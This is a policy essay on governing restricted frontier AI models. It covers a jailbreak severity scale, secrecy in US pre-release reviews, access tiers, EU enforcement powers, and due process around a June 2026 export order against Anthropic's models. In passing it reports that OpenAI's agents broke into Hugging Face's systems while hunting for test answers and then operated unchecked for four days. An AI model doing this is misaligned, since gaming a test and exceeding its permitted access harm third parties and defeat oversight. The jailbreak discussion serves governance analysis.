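The dispute over Fable 5 in June was partly about whether the reported jailbreak mattered, and the two sides had no common way to measure that. Even *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, could say only that the researchers had "apparently" extracted information useful for attacks. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 (informative) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

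The score depends on four questions.

1. How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
2. How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into a real attack?
4. How easily could an attacker learn the method?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the scoring stops at 0. Otherwise the four answers add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it.

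Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the model would add nothing.

If Anthropic's account of June is right, the jailbreak of Fable 5 would also score 0, because much weaker models could do everything in the report. If the government's account is right, the jailbreak unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5 and would score near the top. The two sides would still have needed an experiment to settle who was right, but the scale would have made clear which one to run, and running it would have taken days.

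Anthropic designed this scale just after losing its best models for over two weeks, and the first rule would have cleared the company. I still think the rule is right, because a restriction that removes nothing from an attacker's reach only hurts everybody else. But it has the same weakness as every moving baseline. As ordinary models become better at hacking, more jailbreaks will score 0 while the world gets more dangerous, so somebody has to track that danger separately.

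The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a similar framework in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that it covers the same four questions, scores each from 0 to 3, and groups them into two categories, how severe a jailbreak is and how likely someone is to use it. A score of 3 for gain means the jailbroken model is about as capable as one with no safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

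Both versions of the scale deal with hacking. Biologists face broader blocks, but there is no equivalent scale for biology jailbreaks, and one would be harder to write. A reviewer needs only an afternoon to check whether Haiku finds the same software flaw. Active Site needed eight weeks and 153 volunteers to find out whether a model's advice would help someone in a laboratory, and the models had changed by the time it published the results.

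## What an access regime should publish

Developers and hospitals get little from careful measurements of danger if they can't find out how those measurements affect them. An access regime is legible if an outsider can tell which rule applies, who decides, and what would change the decision. Legibility doesn't require anyone to publish everything they know, and it doesn't make a rule fair. For example, a rule that admitted only companies with over $10 billion in revenue would be legible but would exclude most hospitals.

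Dean Ball sharply criticized the American regime in a June essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, in which he called the new executive order involuntary preapproval. Ball wrote that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model cleared. Even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the wide release of a model as capable as Mythos. If Ball was right, officials had not yet made a rule that a leak or a lawsuit could reveal.

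Users also need to know the rules, and some need to know them before an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company turned to a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the forensic work, according to a letter signed by five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). A company in that position needs to know beforehand how to get fewer refusals and how long approval takes.

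### Five questions and a refusal

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but they wanted to see the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", partly because Congress was trying to write a law on the same subject. They also argued that secrecy favours the largest developers.

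A month earlier, in the Tech Policy Press article *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) had argued that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about the framework. The table shows what was public on each question in early November.

| De Mooy's question | What outsiders could tell |
|---|---|
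| What makes a model covered? | The NSA director decides, using a classified test of cyber ability. The threshold is secret. |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model. Officials have published nothing about extensions or expiry. |
| Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria? | The developer and the government choose together. The criteria are secret. |
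| What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? | Officials have published no way to challenge one. |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Neither side has to disclose the results, or even that a review took place. |

The Protect Democracy Project tried to get better answers through its lawsuit. In September the government produced 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October, officials withheld all 30 records they had found in response, totaling 60 pages.

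Officials did have to supply an index of what they were withholding, and it is surprisingly informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, so a written version existed by then. Another 28 records, nearly all emails, dated from 25 June to 17 September, told AI developers which trusted partners were cleared to use a covered model early. The index therefore supports July's anonymously sourced report that officials were approving partner lists. It doesn't show that developers had to obey, so the White House can still call the arrangement voluntary.

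Protect Democracy had also asked what legal authority the government was relying on. Officials identified a single record, a draft executive order from 24 May, and withheld that too.

### What secrecy can protect

Some of this information could help an attacker. Suppose a model passes a government test by breaking into a copy of a water company's control system through an unfixed flaw. Publishing the test and the result would help criminals find the flaw. They could also use a published list of trusted partners to choose which accounts to steal.

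Published tests are also easier to game, because developers can train models on the questions. Models may even look for the answers themselves. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test.

When officials refused to release the records, they also said that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security" and that they had derived the partner lists from developers' confidential customer lists. Defenders of the secrecy have also pointed out that the framework is still evolving, according to the Daily Signal. This is a fair point if officials are still learning what to measure, because a threshold can be awkward to change once companies have planned around it.

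The White House has been less persuasive about unclassified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a spokesperson told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which states a preference without giving a reason. Officials had also told companies in August that they would hold a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

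Every good reason for secrecy involves protecting something specific, such as a test question, an unfixed flaw or a customer's name. None of these reasons justifies not telling a developer which official will decide, or by what date.

Export controls show how to separate the two. De Mooy writes that for decades the US government published the encryption key length or chip performance that triggered its rules, but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could work out whether it needed a licence without learning how the government would examine its product.

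It makes sense to publish the categories of danger but keep the test items secret, just as a school publishes a syllabus but not the exam paper. If officials announce that they will test whether a model can write working browser exploits, a developer may respond by making the model worse at writing them, which is what the officials want. But if they release the exercises, the developer can train the model to fail those exercises without removing its ability to write exploits.

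Choosing a number to publish is harder. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ elementary calculations used in training, and an earlier US rule set it at 10²⁶. Developers can predict a model's total before training starts. De Mooy regards such thresholds only as a first screen, because better algorithms need less computing and further training can add abilities with little extra computing. GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability over GLM-5.2, for example, came entirely from further training, so a threshold that counted only the base model's training would have treated the two alike.

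Statistics about applicants should be among the safest things to publish. Suppose an agency or company reported that 400 organisations applied for a model in six months, that it admitted 250 and refused 120, and that the median decision took nine days. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this, but a small hospital could judge whether applying was worth the trouble. If a category is so small that an exact count would identify its members, the publisher could give a range.

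Secrecy also makes the testing less useful. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that a government evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If the public doesn't know who the evaluators are or what criteria they use, people can attribute a pass to favouritism or a failure to a grudge.

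The senators suggested a practical format: an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Members of Congress with clearance could then check whether the information in the annex needed to be classified or was merely embarrassing.

### Writing down who gets what

Companies can make their own access decisions easier to follow. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) criticized developers' decisions as ad hoc and opaque, and proposed that each frontier developer adopt a Responsible Access Policy. For example, OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted.

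Under such a policy, a developer would do at least three things.

1. Test what the model can do under each style of access, such as chat, fine-tuning or downloadable weights.
2. Assess how much risk different groups of users pose, given their goals, skill, time and resources.
3. Commit in advance to the conditions under which it will grant or withdraw each style of access for each group.

Kembery and Reed suggested recording the results in an Access Assessment Matrix, with styles of access along one side and groups of users along the other. A developer would use it to weigh the risks and benefits of each combination. The version below shows what three groups could do in early December with one model, which Anthropic sells as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. I have divided access by type of work because Anthropic mostly divides it that way.

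| Type of access | Ordinary paying customer | Individual with Defense Access | Testing firm with Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding and office work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looking for software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing exploits | No, a weaker model answers | Mostly blocked | Yes, for authorised work |
| Most biology research | No, a weaker model answers | Needs separate approval | Needs separate approval |
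| Downloading the weights | No | No | No |

This table shows users which rule applies, but each cell also needs a short explanation of what would change that rule. One example is the cell on exploits for an individual with Defense Access.

- The risk is that a criminal might pass the identity checks and use the model for a full attack, which the filters would no longer stop.
- The benefit is that independent researchers can prove a flaw is real, which helps to persuade a software company to fix it.
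- The alternative is GLM-5.3, which can also write exploits and which anyone can download.
- The condition for change might be that Anthropic will allow this work once a downloadable model matches its own model on an agreed test. It would check every three months.

I invented this condition, and Anthropic might have good reasons to reject it. A bug hunter who disagreed with it would still know what evidence to bring.

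Anthropic has adopted much of this approach for cybersecurity, though in separate documents and without using Kembery and Reed's name for it. It has tested what each tier allows, published the evidence that applicants need, and tied its filter on flaw-finding to what other widely available models can do. The largest gap is in the third part of the policy, where Kembery and Reed wanted developers to say beforehand when they would withdraw access. Anthropic mostly leaves this to its own discretion. OpenAI's chart of which models refuse less for Daybreak Blue and Red users looks even more like the matrix, but it gives the outcomes without the risk assessments behind them.

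Even a complete matrix would mislead people if its categories were vague. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* reports that Fable 5's filters blocked the tasks in Program Bench, a programming test, in June. A programmer who had read that the filters covered cybersecurity might not have expected that. Kembery and Reed also worried that a poorly applied policy could reduce the appetite for legislation without making access more responsible.

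### What Europe publishes

The European Union sets out its regulator's powers in a public law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on each other.

1. Under Article 91, the office can demand a developer's documentation and other information it needs to check compliance.
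2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate risks of large-scale harm. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API or other means, including source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk. In an extreme case it can make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A demand for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the office wants and by when, and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a developer that ignores a demand can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission has also published a regulation on how it will carry out evaluations and impose fines. A developer that receives a demand can therefore look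 up whether the office has the power to make it, which Anthropic could not easily do with the directive it received in June.

The office used Article 91 within weeks, sending its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many concerned copyright and training data. Others covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

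The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts dispute whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

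Article 92 is at an earlier stage. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Accounts of the office's first four months mention requests for information but no completed evaluation. Staffing may slow the article's implementation. Christoph wrote in May that the unit overseeing the riskiest models was small, and cited a recommendation to have at least 160 people doing this work by 2030.

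The Commission regards removing a model from the market as a real possibility. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Europe's practice is much less open than its law. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, explains that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". These take place in private. The Commission did not publish a list of who received the August requests, and in September it declined to discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU.

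These powers also don't help the many users who want to know whether they can get access. A developer can learn from Articles 91 and 92 what the regulator may demand of it, but a German bank can't learn whether it qualifies for Mythos. The EU is clearly ahead of the United States on who decides and under what law, but the best public information on eligibility still comes from the companies.

### A model disclosure list

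A company could publish the following items for each model it restricts, and an agency could publish them for each review. The list draws on De Mooy's questions, the senators' letter, and Kembery and Reed's policy, but the time limits are my suggestions. None of the items requires anyone to reveal a test question, an unfixed flaw or a customer's name.

Someone also has to check that the agency or company publishes what is on the list. De Mooy proposes that an agency that fails to report should have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that repeated failures should send the scheme back to Congress. The external auditors that signatories of the September accord have promised to hire could check the companies' figures.

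Within seven days of imposing a restriction, publish:

1. The model and the abilities that the restriction covers, with the kind of danger it is meant to prevent.
2. The law, contract term or voluntary request behind it, and whether officials asked for changes to the model.
3. The office or job title of whoever decides, and any outside body with a say over who gets access.
4. The start date, the latest end date, the grounds for an extension, and what happens if nobody decides in time.
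5. Who may apply, what evidence they need, how long a decision should take, and where to challenge it.
6. What each group of users can and cannot do, in a table like the one above.
7. The evidence that would loosen or tighten the restriction, and the date of the next review.

Every six months, publish:

8. The number of applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals of access, with the median waiting time, by type of organisation and country.
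9. The number of models reviewed, how long each review took, and how it ended.
10. The kinds of information withheld, the reason for each, and who outside the organisation has checked that reason.

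## Fair procedure for those refused access and developers told to withhold a model

Published rules are of limited use to people who can't challenge a mistaken decision. If the government orders a developer to withdraw a model, the developer can lose much of its income overnight, and the dispute is about what the model can do. American law gives the developer some protection, though less than usual when officials use export controls. When Anthropic or OpenAI turns down a security researcher, the researcher loses a tool, and the dispute is about who the researcher is. The law gives the researcher very little protection, because a private company made the decision.

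If a hospital fails to get onto the government's list of trusted partners, the Constitution applies in principle because officials helped to decide. But the hospital's claim is less clear because it is asking for access it never had.

### How fair procedure would have worked on 12 June

The US government cannot legally take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that the Supreme Court looks for notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Decisions about AI models also need reasons, because people can't contest a decision that hasn't been explained to them. They need a deadline too, because models go out of date within months. An appeal lets someone else check the decision for mistakes.

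| Element | What happened on 12 June | What a fair version could have looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Phone calls, then an order that took effect at once | A written warning that named the suspected fault, even if only hours ahead |
| Reasons | No details in the letter, and only verbal evidence | A description of the jailbreak and what it let an attacker do |
| A chance to answer | Calls that the two sides remember differently | Time to try the same requests on other models and submit the results |
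| An unbiased decider | Commerce alone, without an interagency review | Someone with no part in the administration's other disputes with Anthropic |
| A deadline | The order lasted until officials chose to lift it | Fixed dates for a ruling and for the order to expire |
| An appeal | Negotiation with the department that had issued the order, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds | A hearing within days before a judge or independent panel |

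The chance to answer was probably the most important of these, because an experiment could have settled much of the dispute. Anthropic had to guess which report had alarmed officials. It believed the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Officials could have asked for a comparison with other models before sending the letter.

Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global, he said that a separate testing centre in the department, then called CAISI, assesses models. If the centre had assessed the jailbreak by 12 June, Anthropic should have received at least a summary that day.

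Anthropic also had reason to doubt that the administration was impartial. A federal judge had concluded that the Pentagon abused its power unconstitutionally by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order when it came. This doesn't show that Commerce acted out of spite, but an outside decision-maker would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

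Customers had even less warning. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every tool that might call Fable 5 and reroute it. Companies couldn't look up the order because, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about it ever appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

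### What export-control law allows

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before an American company exports certain technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considered this at least a plausible basis for the June order. The Act fits model weights best, because a company that gives them to a foreign engineer is handing over the technology itself. It is much less clear that a customer in Paris who asks a model a question and reads the answer has received an export.

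Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found several weaknesses in the government's position. Lutnick had cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic would have needed a licence for a Canadian employee on a temporary visa.

Commerce also had to explain how someone inside the United States could receive an export. Under its rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if the company "releases" the technology. The department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Fable users never see the model's weights or source code.

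Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract the technology by asking enough questions. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet under the rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export. It's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should matter more.

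Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use hacking tools. This would support controlling those answers. To justify blocking the rest, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate them from the controlled ones.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the existing law didn't cover such use. That seems the better reading, but the June order could work without a court deciding the question. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it misread the law, so it complied within hours.

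### Why a court might never rule

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how American agencies make decisions, normally lets a company ask a federal court to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary. But the U.S. Code exempts most export-control work from the Act's sections on court review, public comment and formal hearings. A developer can generally still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't easily argue that they misjudged the evidence, which was Anthropic's main complaint.

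Legion LegalTech, an American company and Anthropic customer, sued the US government over the order on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed its complaint.

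After such a reversal, the government can argue that the case is moot, meaning that a court has nothing left to decide. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, dismissed an exporter's appeal and vacated the lower court's judgment after the State Department ended its policy of denying that exporter's licence applications. Officials can therefore restrict a company for months or years, then lift the restriction and leave no ruling to guide the next case.

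Courts sometimes let a case continue after the government lifts a restriction, if the government seems likely to impose it again. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, a leader of the White House's AI task force, has said that the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". A developer could cite this in court. But once the restriction is lifted, the developer has little reason to keep suing and antagonise the department that can restrict its model again.

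The June executive order doesn't help either. It states that it creates no "right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that anyone can enforce against the government, language that presidents routinely include. A developer couldn't sue officials for ignoring the order's 30-day limit, and a hospital couldn't sue them for passing over the critical infrastructure that the order is supposed to protect.

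### When the Constitution requires a hearing

An executive order can't remove constitutional rights, so due process still applies to anyone who has something the government can take away. In *Board of Regents v. Roth*, the Supreme Court held that a university owed a professor neither a hearing nor a reason when it didn't renew his one-year contract. He had hoped to stay, but the contract gave him no legitimate claim to another year. In *Bell v. Burson*, the Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without adequate procedure.

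Anthropic's position in June was more like the driver's, because it had a finished product on sale and the order destroyed much of that product's value. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognise a similar interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, even if the developer has spent a lot of money preparing to train it. They advise Congress to specify when a developer's entitlement begins and ends.

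A hospital that asks to become a trusted partner is more like the professor. It could also try an equal-protection claim. The Supreme Court has allowed a single person to bring one, in a case where a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner but only 15 feet from others. The hospital would have to show that officials admitted a similar hospital and had no rational basis for the difference. It would struggle even to find that other hospital while the criteria and the partners' names are secret.

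Organisations with good connections may not need to sue. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) reports that one law firm noticed the order had no criteria for trusted partners and urged companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances. The Center for American Progress gives a more alarming example, in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a model before an election.

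Once someone has an interest that the Constitution protects, a court decides how much procedure they deserve by weighing the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

- how important the private interest is;
- how likely the current procedure is to get the decision wrong, and how much a further safeguard would help;
- the government's own interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The June order affected a large private interest, and the risk of error was high because officials and Anthropic disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. The government's interest in preventing cyberattacks was also very strong. Together, these factors favour letting officials act first and holding a prompt hearing afterwards.

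### Whether withholding a model restricts speech

If a model or its answers count as speech, a ban on releasing the model may be a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before it happens. Courts very rarely allow prior restraints. Mark and Scher cite the Pentagon Papers case, where the government would have had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

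A licensing system has an easier test to meet. It generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a rule that the government must justify each refusal. The June order would have done badly on this test because it had no published standard, set no date for a final decision, left only a narrow route to court and required Anthropic to seek permission.

But nobody knows whether the test applies, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher think that model weights probably aren't speech, because weights instruct a machine and humans can't read them. They think that training code probably is speech, and that text someone produces with a model is probably that person's speech. Courts might then apply their strictest review to a safety test that looks for answers on particular subjects, though Mark and Scher expect some such tests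 to survive because preventing mass-casualty attacks is such a strong reason for them.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that a licensing scheme for weights should include free-speech protections whatever the courts decide. This is good advice for hosted models too. Officials with sound evidence would lose little by having to explain it to a judge, and their decision would be more likely to survive a challenge.

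The government's position is probably weakest against someone who wants to publish a model for everyone to download. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models. An order against one American developer would also be futile if a foreign one had already published a comparable model. A similar problem arose in 1979, when a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

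### What binds a private company

The Constitution restricts only the government, so Anthropic and OpenAI don't owe applicants a hearing. They must still obey their contracts and the general laws on discrimination, competition and deceptive business practices. A researcher could complain if a company refused people because of their religion or lied about its criteria. But a researcher would usually have no claim if a reviewer simply misjudged them, and the companies' terms give them wide discretion.

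This could change when officials make the real decision. Courts can treat a company's action as the government's own if officials forced the company to take it. The US government reviews every application for Anthropic's Specialized Access, and officials have told developers which trusted partners they may admit early. An applicant would still have to prove that the government, rather than Anthropic, was responsible for the refusal, which is difficult if the applicant isn't told the reason.

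Government lists of trusted people can also be hard to challenge. In *Morrison v. Noem*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a traveller sued after the Department of Homeland Security removed him from Global Entry, which speeds approved people through airport checks. The department reinstated him and then argued that the case was moot. A mistaken removal from an AI company's programme could harm a security professional far more than losing Global Entry harms a traveller.

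### Balancing wrongful refusals against wrongful approvals

A company can still use the *Mathews* factors to decide how good its appeals should be. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a programme for security researchers, and 900 are genuine while 100 are impostors planning crimes. The first review refuses 90 of the genuine researchers and approves 10 of the impostors, so half of the 180 people it refuses are genuine.

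Each wrongful refusal costs a researcher $5,000 in lost work. If there is an appeal, 80 of the genuine researchers and 30 of the impostors use it, and each second review costs $500. Giving reasons helps genuine researchers send the right evidence, but it also helps a few impostors. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | No appeal | Appeal without reasons | Appeal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine researchers refused | 90 | 60 | 30 |
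| Impostors approved | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Value of the corrected refusals | $0 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of the second reviews | $0 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| Gain, before any harm from the extra impostors | $0 | $95,000 | $245,000 |

The best choice depends on how much harm an approved impostor would do on average. Below $75,000, the company should offer the appeal and give its reasons. Between $75,000 and $95,000, it should offer an appeal without giving its reasons. Above $95,000, it shouldn't offer this appeal.

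If one impostor in 100 would cause $5 million of damage, the average harm per impostor is $50,000, and the company should give reasons. If one in 50 would, the average is $100,000, and even the appeal without reasons does more harm than good. Only damage that the impostor could not have done with a downloadable model should count.

The right procedure therefore depends on the tier. Anthropic's filters for Defense Access still block most attempts at a full cyber operation, so an impostor with that access could do much less than one with Red Team Access. Individual researchers apply for Defense Access, so there is a strong case for giving them reasons for a refusal and a chance to appeal. For Red Team Access, a company could first make the second review more accurate, perhaps by holding a live interview or calling a past client.

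Companies can also explain many refusals safely. An impostor learns almost nothing from being told "your certificate has expired", but one who is told "your payment card matches one from a fraud case" will know to change cards.

Companies left to themselves will probably offer too few appeals. In the example, the company pays the $55,000 for second reviews, while researchers receive most of the benefit. The company also takes the blame if an impostor causes a disaster, but hardly anyone hears about a researcher who lost a month's work.

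### Proposals for a statute

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. On the day of the shutdown it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mark and Scher explain that this needs an act of Congress because the Supreme Court now expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance. Judges also no longer defer to an agency's own reading of its powers.

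The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It wants these safeguards to cover open-weight models and to apply whichever law officials use. Covering every law is essential, because if Congress passed a fair procedure for AI models but left the export-control exemptions in place, officials could avoid the procedure by sending another private letter.

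Under a more detailed plan from the Atlantic Council, the Commerce Department would publish which abilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be, how much notice developers get and how they can appeal. Before suspending a public model, officials would have to write a finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

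The Center for American Progress regards two bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. The AI Kill Switch Act's bipartisan sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced it on 23 July as an amendment to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 (Yona, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, 2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). In October, the Cato Institute wrote that no specific statute yet constrained how the executive could punish AI companies.

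The bill responds to a different danger from the one officials cited in June. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) focuses its case for the bill on OpenAI's models, which broke into Hugging Face and operated unchecked on the internet for four days. Anthropic said in June that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. If the bill's power applied only after a catastrophe, it probably wouldn't have covered Fable 5, and officials could still have used export controls.

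Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed going further. Rozenshtein reports that in a June essay, shortly before the shutdown, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", and called for protection against political favouritism. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and put evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

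Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control. Written standards and appeals would make capture less likely, because a smaller rival could show that officials had treated it differently from those companies.

Fair procedure would be especially important if officials had the power to block training. A developer whose model is already on sale has customers, test results and a fairly strong constitutional claim. A developer may have none of these when officials stop its training run, so it would depend almost entirely on the protections Congress wrote into the law.

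### Acting first and reviewing quickly

The main objection to these procedures is that they take too long. Mark and Scher say a major federal rule can spend up to 90 days with the White House budget office, 30 to 60 days out for public comment and up to 90 more in a final review. That adds up to seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Open-weight models have recently taken only four to seven months to match the best closed models at hacking.

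This is a good reason for Congress to let an AI regulator update its technical standards faster, but not to deny an individual developer a hearing, since a hearing doesn't require a new rule. American law already allows exceptions for emergencies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a court accepted that aviation agencies could skip public comment on a rule to keep people who posed security risks from holding pilots' licences.

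An emergency order for an AI model could work as follows. The 48-hour report to Congress and the 30-day limit come from the Atlantic Council, and the other steps are one way to complete the procedure.

1. An official signs a written order that names the model and the dangerous ability. It takes effect immediately and goes no further than it needs to.
2. Within 48 hours, the official sends the finding to Congress and the evidence to the developer. If some of the evidence is classified, the developer gets a summary, and a lawyer with security clearance sees the rest.
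3. Within seven days, testers try the disputed requests on the model and on other widely available ones. An independent decider hears both sides, then keeps, narrows or ends the order.
4. After 30 days, the order expires unless officials bring new evidence.

Under this timetable, Anthropic would have had a ruling by 19 June, 11 days before Commerce lifted the controls. The 30-day limit alone wouldn't have helped, because it would have run until 12 July. An early hearing therefore helps a developer more than an expiry date does. Officials could still stop a dangerous model within hours.

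The same approach can't work for open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. Any review would have to happen beforehand, and it would need a firm deadline so that officials couldn't block a model by never deciding.

### Who could decide impartially

The Atlantic Council wants the government's testing centre to examine models, and would let the Commerce Department's export-control bureau restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from the centre. This would separate the people who judge the evidence from those who issue the order. The centre is an obvious choice because it already tests frontier models under agreements with their developers.

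It is now poorly equipped to do this. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April, its director lost the job within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is filling in.

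Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money. But if the White House wanted a model restricted, the developer would have good reason to doubt a finding from staff who reported to it. Developers may also stop sharing information with the centre if doing so can lead to an order against them, as the Atlantic Council points out.

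Private evaluators aren't independent either, because developers can limit their access or stop using them. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test AI models. Such an authority would need leaders with fixed terms and a budget that neither the White House nor the developers could easily cut.

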